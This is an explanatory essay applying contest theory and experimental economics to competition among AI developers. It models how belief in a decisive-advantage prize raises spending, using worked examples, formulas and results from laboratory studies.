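# AI competition for market share and a decisive-advantage prize

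## Market shares, winner-take-all prizes and decisive advantage

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, and revenue divides among them roughly according to how good their products are and how well they sell them. Some people in and around the industry think one developer may also eventually gain a lead in AI that no rival can ever close, which would be worth far more than a share of the market. Economists have long had separate models for rewards that rivals share and those that one winner takes whole. A firm that expects both kinds of reward has a harder problem, because the money it spends on a better product this year may also raise its chance of gaining the lasting lead. The prospect of that lead, even though it may not be achievable, then partly determines how much the firm spends, how fast it moves and how much care it takes.

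### Contests

In a contest, rivals spend effort or money they cannot recover to increase their share of a reward or their chance of winning it. Examples in Carmen Beviá and Luis Corchón's *An Introduction to Contests* (2024) include election campaigns, lawsuits, lobbying, wars, sport and research. Much of the theory goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, who argued in 1967 that firms use up most of a monopoly's profit in fighting to secure it.

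Suppose two food stalls at a fair compete for 400 dollars in lunch sales, a total that stays the same whatever the owners do. Visitors split between the stalls in proportion to what each owner spent on signs and flyers, so an owner who spends 60 dollars against a rival's 40 takes 240 of the 400. A contest success function is the rule that turns everyone's efforts into shares of a reward, or into chances of winning it.

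Suppose both owners spend 50 dollars. Each takes 200 and keeps 150. But an owner who spent 100 while the other stayed at 50 would take two thirds of the trade and keep about 167, so the arrangement is unlikely to last. If both spend 100, each keeps 100, and an owner who alone moved to 120 or 80 would keep only about 98. This is a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, because neither owner can gain by changing their own spending alone. It is also a symmetric equilibrium, since both spend the same amount. Both would be better off spending 50, because the trade would still split evenly, but they would both have to cut their spending.

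In many contests, identical rivals end up behaving identically. Corchón (2007), in *The theory of contests*, proved that under fairly standard conditions a contest among identical rivals has exactly one equilibrium, and that it is symmetric, meaning that all rivals make the same choice. In the example of the stalls, if one owner spent 150 dollars on signs and the other spent 50, another dollar on signs would bring the big spender about 50 cents and the small spender about 1.50 dollars. The big spender would therefore cut back and the small spender would spend more, until both spent the same amount.

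The same rule can also describe a gamble. Suppose a wedding party will place a single 400-dollar order with one of the stalls, and each owner's chance of getting it equals her share of the advertising. If the owners care only about average takings, in equilibrium each still spends 100 dollars on advertising. In *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2020) had subjects compete for 100 units of experimental money. In some rounds the subjects shared the prize in proportion to performance, in others a lottery with the same proportions picked one winner, and in others the best performer took everything. Theory predicts equal effort under sharing and under the lottery, but subjects put in more under the lottery. They worked hardest when the best performer took everything, as theory predicts. In the version where luck mattered less to performance, the predicted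 average payoff was 38 units under sharing or the lottery, and zero when the best performer took everything.

That last gap comes from a property called sharpness, which measures how strongly a small difference in effort changes the chance of winning. Beviá and Corchón's *Contest Success Functions* (2024) places racing near the high end, since a little extra effort is enough to win. An election with captive voters is near the low end, because every candidate keeps some share however much the others spend.

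### A market and a patent race

In one common picture of AI rivalry, a firm with a slightly better model earns slightly more, its rival earns slightly less, and both stay in business. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two AI developers along these lines. Each firm's profit at any moment rises with its own technology level and falls with its rival's, and in their leading example a contest success function sets the firms' shares. A firm that stops developing keeps earning from the technology it already has. Fudenberg and Koh assume this smooth split rather than estimating it from AI firms' sales. The assumption seems a fair approximation where customers compare products and can buy from whichever firm they like.

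In a patent race, by contrast, firms compete to be first with an invention, and the first takes the patent and the market that comes with it. *Publish or perish* (Parchomovsky, 2000) describes the usual model, in which the second inventor accepts the loss and disappears. The competition is a race because the payoff jumps at the moment of discovery. A firm that finishes a week late may earn far less than the one that finishes first, however similar their work.

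A winner-take-all prize can produce fierce competition or almost none. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, study an invention that would repay one firm's research but not the research of two firms that both keep going until one succeeds. In their simplest case, a firm's chance of discovery grows with the time it has spent on research, so the firm that started first stays ahead for as long as it keeps working. The leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against an active rival, and from then on it will not quit. The follower can foresee this and does best to drop out at once, however small the leader's head start, even though it might have made the discovery first by luck.

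That result holds only if the follower cannot overtake the leader. If research runs in stages, a firm that is behind may still complete the first stage before the leader, and if firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay, a follower may catch up before the leader can respond. Fudenberg and colleagues find that in such races, firms compete hard when they are nearly level, and the others give up once one is far enough ahead. Real followers also have options that the race model leaves out. In Parchomovsky's example, an inventor publishes research findings to stop a competitor from getting the patent.

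A lagging firm should therefore keep improving in the market, because each improvement earns something, but it should spend on the patent race only if it has some hope of becoming the favorite.

### Leads that erode and leads that last

A firm can benefit from being early even without a patent. Marvin Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage* defines the term as the benefit a firm gets from entering a new market early. According to Lieberman, the benefit lasts only if the pioneer can keep its technology to itself, the pioneer can buy up scarce resources before others arrive (though this seldom brings a large advantage in practice), customers face costs when they switch sellers, or the product has network effects, meaning that people prefer the version others already use.

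Followers also have advantages. They can build on the pioneer's research, let the pioneer pay to educate buyers, and enter once it is clear which design most customers want. Where technology moves quickly, they also get more chances to overtake the pioneer. Lieberman notes that first movers are often less successful than later entrants, and that advisers frequently tell established companies to be fast followers. Early market share is a poor guide to which pioneers will last. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First Mover Advantage Once Unquestioned Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* reports that Lieberman and his co-author Montgomery suggest researchers look at profits instead, since the first firm in a market will have the biggest share at some point whether or not it succeeds.

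A decisive strategic advantage is much stronger. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than people. Bostrom asked whether a single AI project might get so far ahead that it held technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The project might not use that ability, but if it did, it could suppress its competitors and set up what he calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top.

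Bostrom accepts that imitation normally holds a leader back, and he puts the typical gap between rivals in strategically important technologies at a few months to a few years. But he doubts that this effect always grows with the size of the lead. A laggard may fall too far behind to use the leader's discoveries, and a leader with a large enough margin may be able to stop leaks or sabotage other projects. The speed of improvement also matters. In one of his examples, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to a crossover point, after which its progress speeds up sharply, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project that starts six months before its nearest rival then finishes three months before the rival reaches the crossover. In that case, a six-month lead, which is ordinary by past standards, would be enough to disable the competition permanently.

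The two kinds of advantage therefore differ in what rivals can still do about the lead, not only in its size. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a study by Tobias Sytsma for RAND, defines a first-mover advantage in AI as a time-limited lead and models when economic feedback would make such a lead permanent. Mateusz, of the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that even a great deal of power may not be decisive. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to get the political outcomes it wanted. That is a good reason to doubt that an AI lead would let one country dictate to another. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a lead could shut out commercial rivals, since a firm can keep its competitors from catching up without governing them.

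### A payoff with both rewards

Neither the plain market model nor the patent race model fits AI firms well. These firms already sell access to their models, and customers can often switch to another firm's model if they come to prefer it. A firm in second place this year still earns revenue, and being first is little guarantee of leading next year. The patent race model omits that revenue, while the market model omits the possibility of a lead that ends the competition, which some influential people expect. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI employee, predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in the same year of "robust military superiority". Both men were writing about countries, chiefly the United States and China. Someone could agree with them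 and still think that no American firm will ever shut out the others, so these essays are only indirect evidence of what AI firms expect for themselves.

The hybrid payoff of a firm that expects both rewards is its market revenue plus its expected gain from the prize, minus its spending. In the food stall example, suppose the fair's organizer may one day make a single stall the permanent, exclusive food seller, a right worth 4,000 dollars. One owner thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the organizer will ever offer it. If the offer comes, she thinks she and her rival each have a 40 percent chance of winning, with a 20 percent chance that neither is far enough ahead. Her expected gain from the prize is then 160 dollars. With 200 dollars of lunch trade and 100 dollars of advertising, her hybrid payoff is 260 dollars. The prize adds almost as much to her payoff as the lunch trade, even though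 she thinks it will probably never be offered. If more signs would improve her chance of winning it, 100 dollars is no longer the right amount to spend.

The market value in this sum is the revenue that the firms divide. The prize value is the extra value of a lasting lead to a single firm. It can be less than everything such a lead could bring in, because the firm might not keep it all. Bostrom thought governments would probably try to nationalize any project on their territory that looked close to superintelligence, and he also mentioned taxation and antitrust law as dangers for a frontrunner.

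Belief is the probability a firm assigns to there being a decisive prize to win. It affects the firm's spending whether or not the prize exists. The stall owner buys the same number of signs even if the organizer never intended to grant an exclusive right.

Sharpness and the required lead describe how hard the prize is to win. When sharpness is high, a small edge in effort changes the odds a great deal, and when it is low, even a large edge leaves much to luck. The required lead is the smallest lead over a rival that secures the prize. If firms finish closer together than that, nobody wins it. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) estimated that a great power 30 years ahead of the rest of the world could have conquered it at several points since the Industrial Revolution. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months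 and three years might be enough. Kokotajlo later wrote that his original argument contained a big mistake, so the figure should carry little weight, but the approach is still useful because a required lead in months means little without knowing how fast the technology is moving.

The simplest form of the hybrid payoff assumes that the same spending helps a firm toward both rewards, which will not always be true. Kokotajlo observed that selling a technology can make it easier to copy, and he imagined leading AI companies that "go quiet", keeping their discoveries secret while investors or governments fund them. Such a company would give up market revenue now for a better chance at the prize.

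## How an expected prize raises spending

If the same spending does help a firm toward both rewards, a short calculation gives the amount each firm will spend.

### The formula

Suppose n identical firms each decide how much to spend, all at the same time. Write x for one firm's spending and X for the total across all firms. The firm receives the share x/X of a market worth V. Every firm also thinks there is a probability q that a decisive-advantage prize exists, worth D to the firm that wins it, and each firm's chance of winning is again x/X. The firm's hybrid payoff is then

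(x/X)V + (x/X)qD − x = (x/X)(V + qD) − x

Because the same fraction multiplies both rewards, the firm behaves as if it were in an ordinary contest for a single reward worth V + qD.

To find the most profitable amount, consider what one more dollar brings in. Let Y be the spending of all the other firms, so that X = x + Y. A small increase in x raises the firm's fraction at the rate Y/X² per dollar. The firm should keep spending until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar:

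Y(V + qD)/X² = 1

The return on an extra dollar falls as x grows, so a firm that goes past this point loses money on each further dollar, and a firm that stops earlier gives up some profit. In a symmetric equilibrium every firm spends the same amount, x\*. The others together then spend Y = (n − 1)x\*, and the total is X = nx\*. Putting these into the condition and solving for x\* gives

x\* = (n − 1)(V + qD)/n²

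This is a standard result with a larger reward. *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) derives (n − 1)/n² for a reward of one.

Together, n firms spend (n − 1)/n of the reward's value. Two firms spend half of it, three spend two thirds, and ten spend nine tenths. Each firm expects a profit of (V + qD)/n².

Spending depends on the belief q and the size of the prize D only through their product, qD. A 10 percent chance of a prize worth 900 has the same effect on spending as a 90 percent chance of a prize worth 100. A firm can therefore think a lasting lead is very unlikely and still spend heavily on it if it thinks the lead would be valuable enough.

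### Three firms and a prize that may not exist

In this example, three firms compete for a market worth $9 billion and a possible prize worth $900 billion. The numbers make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates.

| Belief in the prize (q) | Market plus expected prize | Spending per firm | Expected payoff if the belief is right | Payoff if there is no prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
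| 0.5% | 13.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1% | 18 | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| 10% | 99 | 22 | 11 | −19 |

If firms believe there is no prize, each spends 2, takes 3 in revenue and keeps 1. If they believe there is a 1 percent chance that a prize exists, spending doubles to 4. At 10 percent, each firm spends 22, eleven times as much as with no prize. The customers, products and number of rivals are the same in all three cases, so the belief alone causes the extra spending.

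If the firms are right that the chance of a prize is 10 percent, each can expect 3 from the market and 30 from the prize, which is a third of 90. After spending 22, each firm is ahead by 11 on average. If no prize exists, each firm spends 22 and earns only 3 in revenue, so it loses 19. The three firms together have then spent 66 to divide a market worth 9.

Even if the belief is right and the average gain is 11, a firm seldom comes out ahead. The prize exists only one time in ten, and a given firm then wins it one time in three, so the firm gains 881 one time in thirty and loses 19 the other 29 times. A firm with a correct belief and a firm with a false one would usually report the same loss, so outsiders could not tell from their accounts which one was mistaken.

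A false belief that there is a prize can wipe out the market's profits even if firms think the prize is very unlikely. In the example, a probability of half a percent is enough. With n firms, profits fall to zero when the expected prize reaches V/(n − 1) and there turns out to be no prize. Each further dollar of expected prize then costs each firm (n − 1)/n² dollars, or about 22 cents with three firms.

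A firm that cuts its spending alone does worse. If two of the firms spend 22 each and the third goes back to spending 2, the third firm's share drops to about 4 percent and its expected payoff drops from 11 to about 2.3. Given what it believes and what its rivals are spending, 22 is the right amount. As with the food stalls, all three would do better if they could agree to spend less. At 2 each, every firm would expect 31. This example assumes that all three hold the same belief about the prize, and a firm that doubts the prize when its rivals do not faces a separate problem.

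The model probably overstates the loss for two reasons. It treats the market as fixed at 9 however much the firms spend, whereas heavy spending on AI research might produce better products and attract more customers. It also sets no limit on spending, but a firm that earns 3 and spends 22 has to raise 19 from investors, who would have to share its belief about the prize or at least expect to sell their stake to someone who does.

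In the model, firms also choose their spending without seeing what their rivals spend, while real companies announce large investments. Hinnosaar shows that in theory this openness raises total spending, because a firm that moves early can spend more to discourage those that follow. If the three firms in the example moved one after another, each seeing what earlier firms had spent, total spending would rise from 66 to about 78. Nelson and Ryvkin (2024), in *Contests with sequential moves*, found the opposite in a laboratory experiment where 333 students competed in groups of three for a prize of 240 points. Average group spending was about 255 when all three chose at once and about 206 when they moved one at a time. Early movers did not spend enough to deter the others, and the last movers responded aggressively instead of backing down. This is some reason to doubt that a firm can make its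 rivals give up by announcing a huge budget.

### A share of the reward or a chance at all of it

The formula adds the market and the prize together, even though the firms divide the market and only one of them gets the prize. This works because the firms in the model are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average payoffs. To such a firm, a third of 900 and a one-in-three chance of 900 are both worth 300. An extra dollar of spending also adds the same amount to either, so the firm spends the same amount in both cases.

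If a government made the winner divide the prize among the three firms in proportion to their spending, risk-neutral firms would still spend 22 each. If the prize existed, each would receive 300 for certain instead of a one-in-three chance of 900, and their average payoff would still be 11. Firms would also spend 22 each if there were no prize and the market were worth 99. In this version of the model, the size of the prize therefore drives the race, whether or not the prize can be divided. That would change if small differences in spending had a large effect on who won, because a firm's chance of winning would no longer match its share of spending.

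Risk-averse firms treat a share of a prize differently from a chance to win all of it. Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2014), in *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments*, point out that the equilibrium for a shared prize does not depend on players' attitudes to risk, because their choices fully determine the payoffs. The corresponding equilibrium for a lottery assumes that players are risk-neutral. Cardona, De Freitas and Rubí‐Barceló (2022), in *Lobbying policy makers*, find that the two kinds of contest are equivalent for risk-neutral lobbyists but not for risk-averse ones.

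Even if firms shared a decisive-advantage prize, they would still face risk, because they would not know in advance whether there would be a prize to share. *Risky Rents* (Guigou, Lovat and Treich, 2017) studies contests for shares of an uncertain reward and finds that risk-averse contestants generally spend less when the reward is riskier. The product qD is therefore not enough to predict what such firms would spend. They should spend less for a 10 percent chance of 900 than for a certain 90, so the figure of 22 would be too high for them. It is hard to say how far this applies to AI companies. An investor with stakes in many companies can afford to lose one of them, while a founder whose wealth is all in one firm might be more careful, or might like long odds.

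### Testing the equivalence

The 2020 experiment by Cason and colleagues, in which lotteries drew more effort than shared prizes, tests this equivalence directly. In it, 144 Purdue University undergraduates each played 20 rounds of all three kinds of contest, against a randomly chosen opponent each round. Each round, both players received 100 francs, the laboratory's currency, and chose an effort between 0 and 100. Each additional unit of effort cost more than the last, so an effort of 50 cost 25 francs and an effort of 100 cost 100.

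The computer then multiplied each player's effort by a random number to get that player's performance. This number lay between 0.5 and 1.5 in half of the sessions and between 0 and 2 in the other half, where luck mattered more. The prize was 100 francs.

| Who gets the prize | Predicted effort, less luck | Observed | Predicted effort, more luck | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best performer takes all | 70.7 | 62.4 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
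| Lottery, chances in proportion to performance | 34.6 | 51.3 | 31.1 | 46.1 |
| Both share, in proportion to performance | 34.6 | 45.2 | 31.1 | 42.4 |

Contrary to the predicted equivalence, lotteries drew somewhat more effort than shared prizes, 13 percent more where luck mattered less and 9 percent more where it mattered more. Players in both contests exceeded the predicted effort by a larger margin, about 30 to 50 percent, even when they shared the prize and there was no single winner. This was costly because each additional unit of effort cost more than the last. In the sessions with less luck, players earned an average of 27.1 francs from sharing and 19.7 from the lottery, against a predicted 38.

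The best explanation for the gap between lotteries and shares seems to be that people like to win. After the main rounds, Cason and colleagues gave each subject another 100 francs and let them compete for a prize of zero, with the computer telling them afterward whether they had won. Almost 60 percent spent some of their francs. The 15 subjects who chose efforts above 60 had also chosen efforts about 9 points higher than everyone else's in all three contests with a real prize. In the statistical analysis, the link between the wish to win and effort was strongest in the lottery, where a player can win outright by chance, and about half as strong when the prize was shared.

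The results give less support to two other explanations, that players enjoy a gamble and that people compete harder when the outcome will be unequal because they hate to end up behind. More than 60 percent of the subjects made cautious choices when offered simple bets, and these cautious subjects put in less effort in all three contests, especially in the lottery, so attitudes to risk should have lowered lottery effort. Subjects' choices between equal and unequal divisions of money with a stranger did not predict their effort.

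When there was no money to win, about two thirds of the subjects chose efforts of 10 or less, while average effort in the same kind of contest for 100 francs was above 50. People will make some effort just to win, but most of their effort in these contests seems to be for the prize.

Other laboratories have had mixed results. Chowdhury and colleagues put students at the University of East Anglia into groups of four to compete for 80 francs. Theory predicted an effort of 15 in every condition. When each unit of effort cost the same, average effort was 26.2 in the lottery and 23.0 with a shared prize, a difference that could be due to chance. When each additional unit cost more than the last, the averages were 29.0 and 17.7, a clear difference. People's choices also varied much less when the prize was shared. The researchers suggest that sharing may have these effects because a shared prize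 has no obvious winner, carries less risk and makes it easier for players to see what their spending earned, but they say their design cannot separate these causes.

However, *Resource allocation contests* (Shupp, Sheremeta and colleagues, 2013) found that people spent less on a single prize than on a shared one. Cason and colleagues report that most studies comparing single-prize lotteries with shared prizes find more effort in the lotteries. A single prize therefore seems likely to raise spending more, but this is not settled and may depend on details such as how costs rise.

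### When winning is worth something in itself

The hybrid formula can easily include the wish to win. In Nelson and Ryvkin's contest, three players chose at the same time how much to spend competing for a 240-point prize. Theory predicted that each would spend 53.3 points, but the students spent 84.9 on average, so the average group spent more in total than the prize was worth. Nelson and Ryvkin then calculated the value, w, that a player would have to place on winning, on top of the money, for the spending to make sense. With three players, equilibrium spending is 2(V + w)/9 each, which is the hybrid formula for three firms with w in place of qD. To match the average of 79.9 points in the last five rounds, w must be about 120 points, or half the value of the prize.

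A firm may spend more on AI than its market justifies because its managers think there is a 10 percent chance of an enormous prize, or because they would hate to come second. The formula gives the same spending in both cases, so heavy spending is not by itself good evidence that a firm believes in a decisive advantage. Measuring that belief would require other evidence, such as what the firm's leaders tell investors or how they react to news that a lead is easier or harder to keep.

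How much people will spend to win apparently depends on the situation, though, so the estimate of 120 points should not be taken as fixed. When Nelson and Ryvkin applied it to the contests where players moved in turn, it predicted far too much spending. For players moving one at a time, it predicted a total of about 284 points, but the students spent about 182 in the last five rounds.

### Who enters

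So far every player has had to take part, but Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), in *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, let people choose whether to compete. Their subjects added up sets of five two-digit numbers by hand for five minutes at a time. They could take a safe 40 cents for each correct answer, or join a group of four competing for 20 dollars. In some rounds the best performer took all the money, and in others the four divided it in proportion to their correct answers. The three opponents were students from earlier sessions whose scores were already on file. Before deciding, each subject saw how those students had done at the safe rate.

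| Opponents | Entered when the best took all | Entered when the prize was shared |
|---|---|---|
| A group weaker than the subject | 91% | 93% |
| A stronger group | 25% | 43% |
| A group with one "superstar" | 7% | 51% |
| All rounds | 41% | 62% |

When one opponent was outstanding, nearly everybody else stayed out of the winner-take-all contest, but about half still entered when the prize was shared. The strongest subjects entered both kinds of contest at about the same rate, so sharing the prize attracted weaker players without deterring stronger ones. Entrants solved 1,509 problems in the shared-prize contests, 40 percent more than the 1,077 solved in the winner-take-all contests. But the people who stayed out kept adding numbers at the safe rate. Including their work, the totals were 2,580 with a shared prize and 2,517 with winner-take-all, so sharing the prize moved effort into the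 contest but hardly changed the total.

The winner-take-all prize in this experiment always went to the best performer, so the experiment does not test the equivalence of shares and lotteries. A weak player in a lottery still has some chance, as a weak firm does in the hybrid model. The experiment is more relevant to cases where firms are unequal and the best one is very likely to win. Laggards may then give up on the prize, which reduces the number of firms that matters in the formula. If one of the three firms in the earlier example left both the market and the race, the other two would each raise their spending from 22 to 24.75, while the total would fall from 66 to 49.5. In practice, market revenue would give a laggard some reason to stay, much as the subjects stayed when they could expect a share of the 20 dollars.

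Subjects also entered too often. Cason and colleagues estimated what each could expect to earn and found that 36 percent of the decisions to enter were mistakes, compared with 8.5 percent of the decisions to stay out. If company founders are similarly overconfident, more of them could enter a race than the payoffs justify.

The students who had to take part performed equally well under both rules, averaging 13.4 correct answers when the best performer took the whole prize and 13.6 when they shared it. In the 2020 experiment, the same change of rule made a large difference to effort. This is probably because students adding numbers against the clock already work about as fast as they can, while subjects in 2020 simply picked a number for their effort and paid for it. An AI firm's budget seems closer to the 2020 experiment, since a firm that can raise the money can buy more computing power.

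### From students to firms

The stakes in these experiments were small. The prize in the 2020 experiment was worth $2.50, and subjects left with an average of $24.50 after an hour and a half. Someone who will pay a dollar for the pleasure of beating a stranger may not pay a billion dollars to beat a rival. A company also has a board, lenders and analysts, whose job is partly to stop this sort of spending. On the other hand, the people who start and lead AI companies may care more about winning than most undergraduates do.

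Laboratory results are better evidence about the direction of an effect than about its size. Economists can change one rule, hold everything else fixed, and see whether people respond as theory predicts, which is impossible with real companies. Most subjects spent more than the equilibrium amount, in several laboratories and under different rules, which is a good reason to think the hybrid formula is more likely too low than too high for people in that position. But there is no standard percentage to add to it. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) reanalyzes pooled data from 30 contests, in which overspending rises with the number of contestants and also depends on how much money they start with. It also looks for differences between countries.

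Practice reduces overspending a little. In the East Anglia experiment, players cut their spending over the first 15 rounds, then mostly stopped adjusting while still spending more than predicted. When all three players chose at once in Nelson and Ryvkin's experiment, the students were still spending about 50 percent more than predicted in the last five of 25 rounds. Firms get plenty of practice in the ordinary market, where results arrive every quarter, but none with a decisive-advantage prize, which at most one firm will ever win. If no such prize exists, they may never find out.

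The experiments also did not test how people respond to a huge but unlikely prize, which is the most unusual part of the AI case. The students at Purdue, East Anglia and Florida State, where Nelson and Ryvkin ran their sessions, all knew that the prize existed and exactly what it was worth. In the three-firm example, the possible prize is a hundred times the size of the market and probably does not exist. People's judgment is least reliable when a huge reward has a small probability, so students offered such a prize might spend far more than the formula predicts or ignore it altogether.

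## How large a lead wins the prize

In the model so far, a firm that outspends its only rival two to one has two-to-one odds of winning the prize. That may be a fair rule for dividing customers, but the chance of winning a decisive advantage could depend on effort quite differently. A slightly better research program might almost guarantee the prize, or even a much better one might not be enough.

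### Sharpness

The usual way to model the first possibility is to raise each firm's spending to a power R, called the sharpness, and set its chance of winning equal to its share of the resulting total. A firm that spends twice as much as its only rival then has a 59 percent chance of winning the prize when R is 0.5, 67 percent when R is 1, 80 percent when R is 2 and 97 percent when R is 5. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, note that spending makes almost no difference to who wins when R is near zero, and that the highest spender's chance of winning approaches 100 percent as R grows without limit.

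Let market shares stay proportional to spending while the chance of the prize depends on R. If Z is the sum of the other firms' spending, each raised to the power R, a firm's hybrid payoff is

(x/X)V + [x^R/(x^R + Z)]qD − x

An extra dollar raises the firm's chance of the prize by Rx^(R−1)Z/(x^R + Z)². When all n firms spend the same amount, Z equals (n − 1)x^R, and the expression shrinks to R(n − 1)/(n²x). That is R times the rate at which the same dollar raises the firm's market share. Setting the combined return on the last dollar equal to one dollar gives

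x\* = (n − 1)(V + RqD)/n²

Sharpness multiplies the prize but does not change the market part. The amounts below are in billions of dollars and use the earlier example of three firms, a $9 billion market and a possible $900 billion prize.

| Sharpness (R) | Spending per firm, q = 1% | Expected payoff | Spending per firm, q = 10% | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 21 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 22 | 11 |
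| 1.5 | 5 | 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 42 | −9 |

The market accounts for 2 of the spending in every row. Doubling R has the same effect on spending as doubling the prize, but it is much worse for the firms, because a sharper contest makes them spend more to compete for a prize of the same size. With R at 1 and a prize of 1,800, each firm would also spend 42 but expect to come out 21 ahead.

### When a firm gives up the race

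The last entry in the table cannot be an equilibrium, because a firm that expects to lose 9 would do better to spend nothing. The formula gives the spending level at which a small change does not help, but a large change still might.

For expected profit not to be negative, each firm's part of the two rewards, (V + qD)/n, must cover its spending. Rearranging gives

(n − 1)R ≤ n + V/(qD)

When the prize is much larger than the market, the last term hardly matters. The limit on R is then about 2 for two firms, 1.5 for three and 1.1 for ten, so a race with more firms breaks down at a lower sharpness.

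Beyond the limit, identical firms may behave differently. Suppose R is 1.8 and the belief is 10 percent. Three firms cannot all race, but two can, each spending 42.75 and expecting to gain 6.75, while the third spends nothing. It leaves the market as well as the race, because its rivals are spending more than nine times what the whole market is worth.

With two firms and no market, the formula applies only up to R = 2. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) explains why economists had often misread what happens above that limit. At R = 3, the formula predicts that two rivals will each spend 6 dollars, or 12 in total, on a prize of 8. When Millner and Pratt ran that contest in a laboratory in 1989, their subjects spent an average of only 3.34 dollars each. At R = 1, where the formula does apply, they spent 2.24 against a predicted 2.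 Baye, Kovenock and de Vries proved that in equilibrium two such rivals together never spend more than the prize on average. Above R = 2, the rivals choose their spending at random, and if they can choose any amount, their average total equals the prize. Once R reaches 2, making the contest sharper therefore does not raise average spending.

If a firm with market revenue gives up on the prize, it does better to stay open and spend only what the market justifies than to close down.

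Suppose two firms share a market worth 125 and see a 10 percent chance of a prize worth 390, so the expected prize is 39. Let R be 5. Each firm spends (125 + 5 × 39)/4 = 80 according to the formula. Each expects half of 125 and half of 39, for a total of 82, so it makes a profit of 2. The condition for non-negative profit holds because R is below its limit of 5.2.

If one firm cuts its spending from 80 to 20 while the other stays at 80, it still gets a fifth of the market, worth 25. Its chance of winning the prize falls to about one in a thousand, but its expected profit rises from 2 to about 5.

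Its rival no longer needs to spend 80 either, and would do best at about 37. The prize is then cheap enough for the first firm to pursue again, so it raises its spending to about 53. The two keep outbidding each other until one is spending about 79 and the other drops back to about 20. No pair of fixed budgets is stable, so in any equilibrium the firms' spending must be partly random.

If two firms compete and the expected prize is smaller than the market, a firm does better to drop out of the race once R exceeds roughly 1 + 2√(V/qD). In this example, that threshold is about 4.6, which R reaches well before profits fall to zero. When the expected prize is larger than the market, rivals near the limit spend more than the market is worth, and a firm that gives up on the prize does best to spend nothing.

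### If the highest spender always wins

Economists call the extreme case, where any lead wins, an all-pay auction, because everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder takes the prize. Suppose two firms compete for an expected prize of 90 with no market revenue. If both plan to spend 40, either could spend 41 and be certain of winning. The same is true at 50 or 60. If both spend 90, each loses 45 on average and would rather spend nothing. But if one spends nothing, the other could win by spending 1.

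In the equilibrium, each firm is equally likely to spend any amount between 0 and 90. A firm that spends 30 beats its rival a third of the time, so it expects to win 30 and makes no profit. The same holds for any other amount up to 90, so neither firm has a reason to change its budget. On average each spends 45, and together they spend the full value of the prize, as they would at R = 2. In line with this, Deng, Gafni and colleagues (2021) find in *From Monopoly to Competition* that when organizers compete to attract contestants and want as much effort as possible, any sharpness of 2 or more is an equilibrium choice for them.

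Random research budgets are more naturally read as companies keeping their rivals guessing than as companies literally choosing by chance, since a rival could beat a budget it could predict. In *The effect of competition in contests* (Baranski and Goel, 2025), contestants do not know each other's costs. A more efficient contestant always puts in more effort than a less efficient one, and each randomizes only within its own range, in case it meets an equally efficient rival. Spending would look less erratic in such a race, since much of the variation would reflect real differences between firms.

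Market revenue does not necessarily restore stability. *A Nested Contest* (Amegashie, 2012) combines a proportional contest with an all-pay auction, which is the hybrid payoff with unlimited sharpness. If the firms are equal, no equilibrium in fixed budgets exists, however small the prize. When two firms spend the same amount, either can raise its chance of winning the prize from one half to certainty by spending slightly more, which is always worth the extra spending.

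Unequal firms may ignore the prize when deciding how much to spend. Suppose one firm values the market at 27 and the expected prize at 3, while its rival, which earns less from any given success, values them at 9 and 1. The stronger firm spends about 5.1 and the weaker about 1.7, the same as they would if there were no prize. To take the prize, the weaker firm would have to spend more than 5.1, and its expected profit would fall from 0.56 to about 0.44. The stronger firm therefore gets the prize without spending anything extra. In Amegashie's model, both firms ignore the prize only if it is a small part of the total reward. If one firm values everything three times as highly as the other, the prize can be at most a ninth of the total, and this limit never exceeds a third, however unequal the firms are.

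### A minimum lead

In all these contests, somebody wins the prize if it exists, but a contest that requires a minimum lead may have no winner. Nalebuff and Stiglitz analyzed such contests in *Prizes and incentives*, a 1983 article about how employers can motivate workers. They remarked that a swimmer can win an Olympic race by a tiny margin, whereas a firm leads its industry only if its market share is significantly higher than its competitors'.

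Suppose each firm's performance is its spending plus some luck, and a firm wins the prize only if it outperforms its rival by at least m. If both firms spend the same amount, the whole lead has to come from luck. An extra dollar then changes the result only if the firm would otherwise have fallen less than a dollar short of m. The chance of that is the density of the difference in the firms' luck at m, which measures how likely that difference is to fall close to m. If the prize certainly exists, an extra dollar is worth D times this density. If the firm believes the prize exists with probability q, the dollar is worth qD times the density to it.

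If luck follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), small differences are common and large ones are rare. In the table below, two firms share a market worth 40, the expected prize is 90, and a difference in luck of one standard deviation has the same effect as spending 60 more. Without the prize, each firm would spend 10.

| Required lead (standard deviations) | Density of luck | Each firm's chance of winning, if the prize exists | Spending per firm |
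|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 50% | 24.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 31% | 21.2 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 16% | 15.7 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 2% | 10.9 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.1% | 10.1 |

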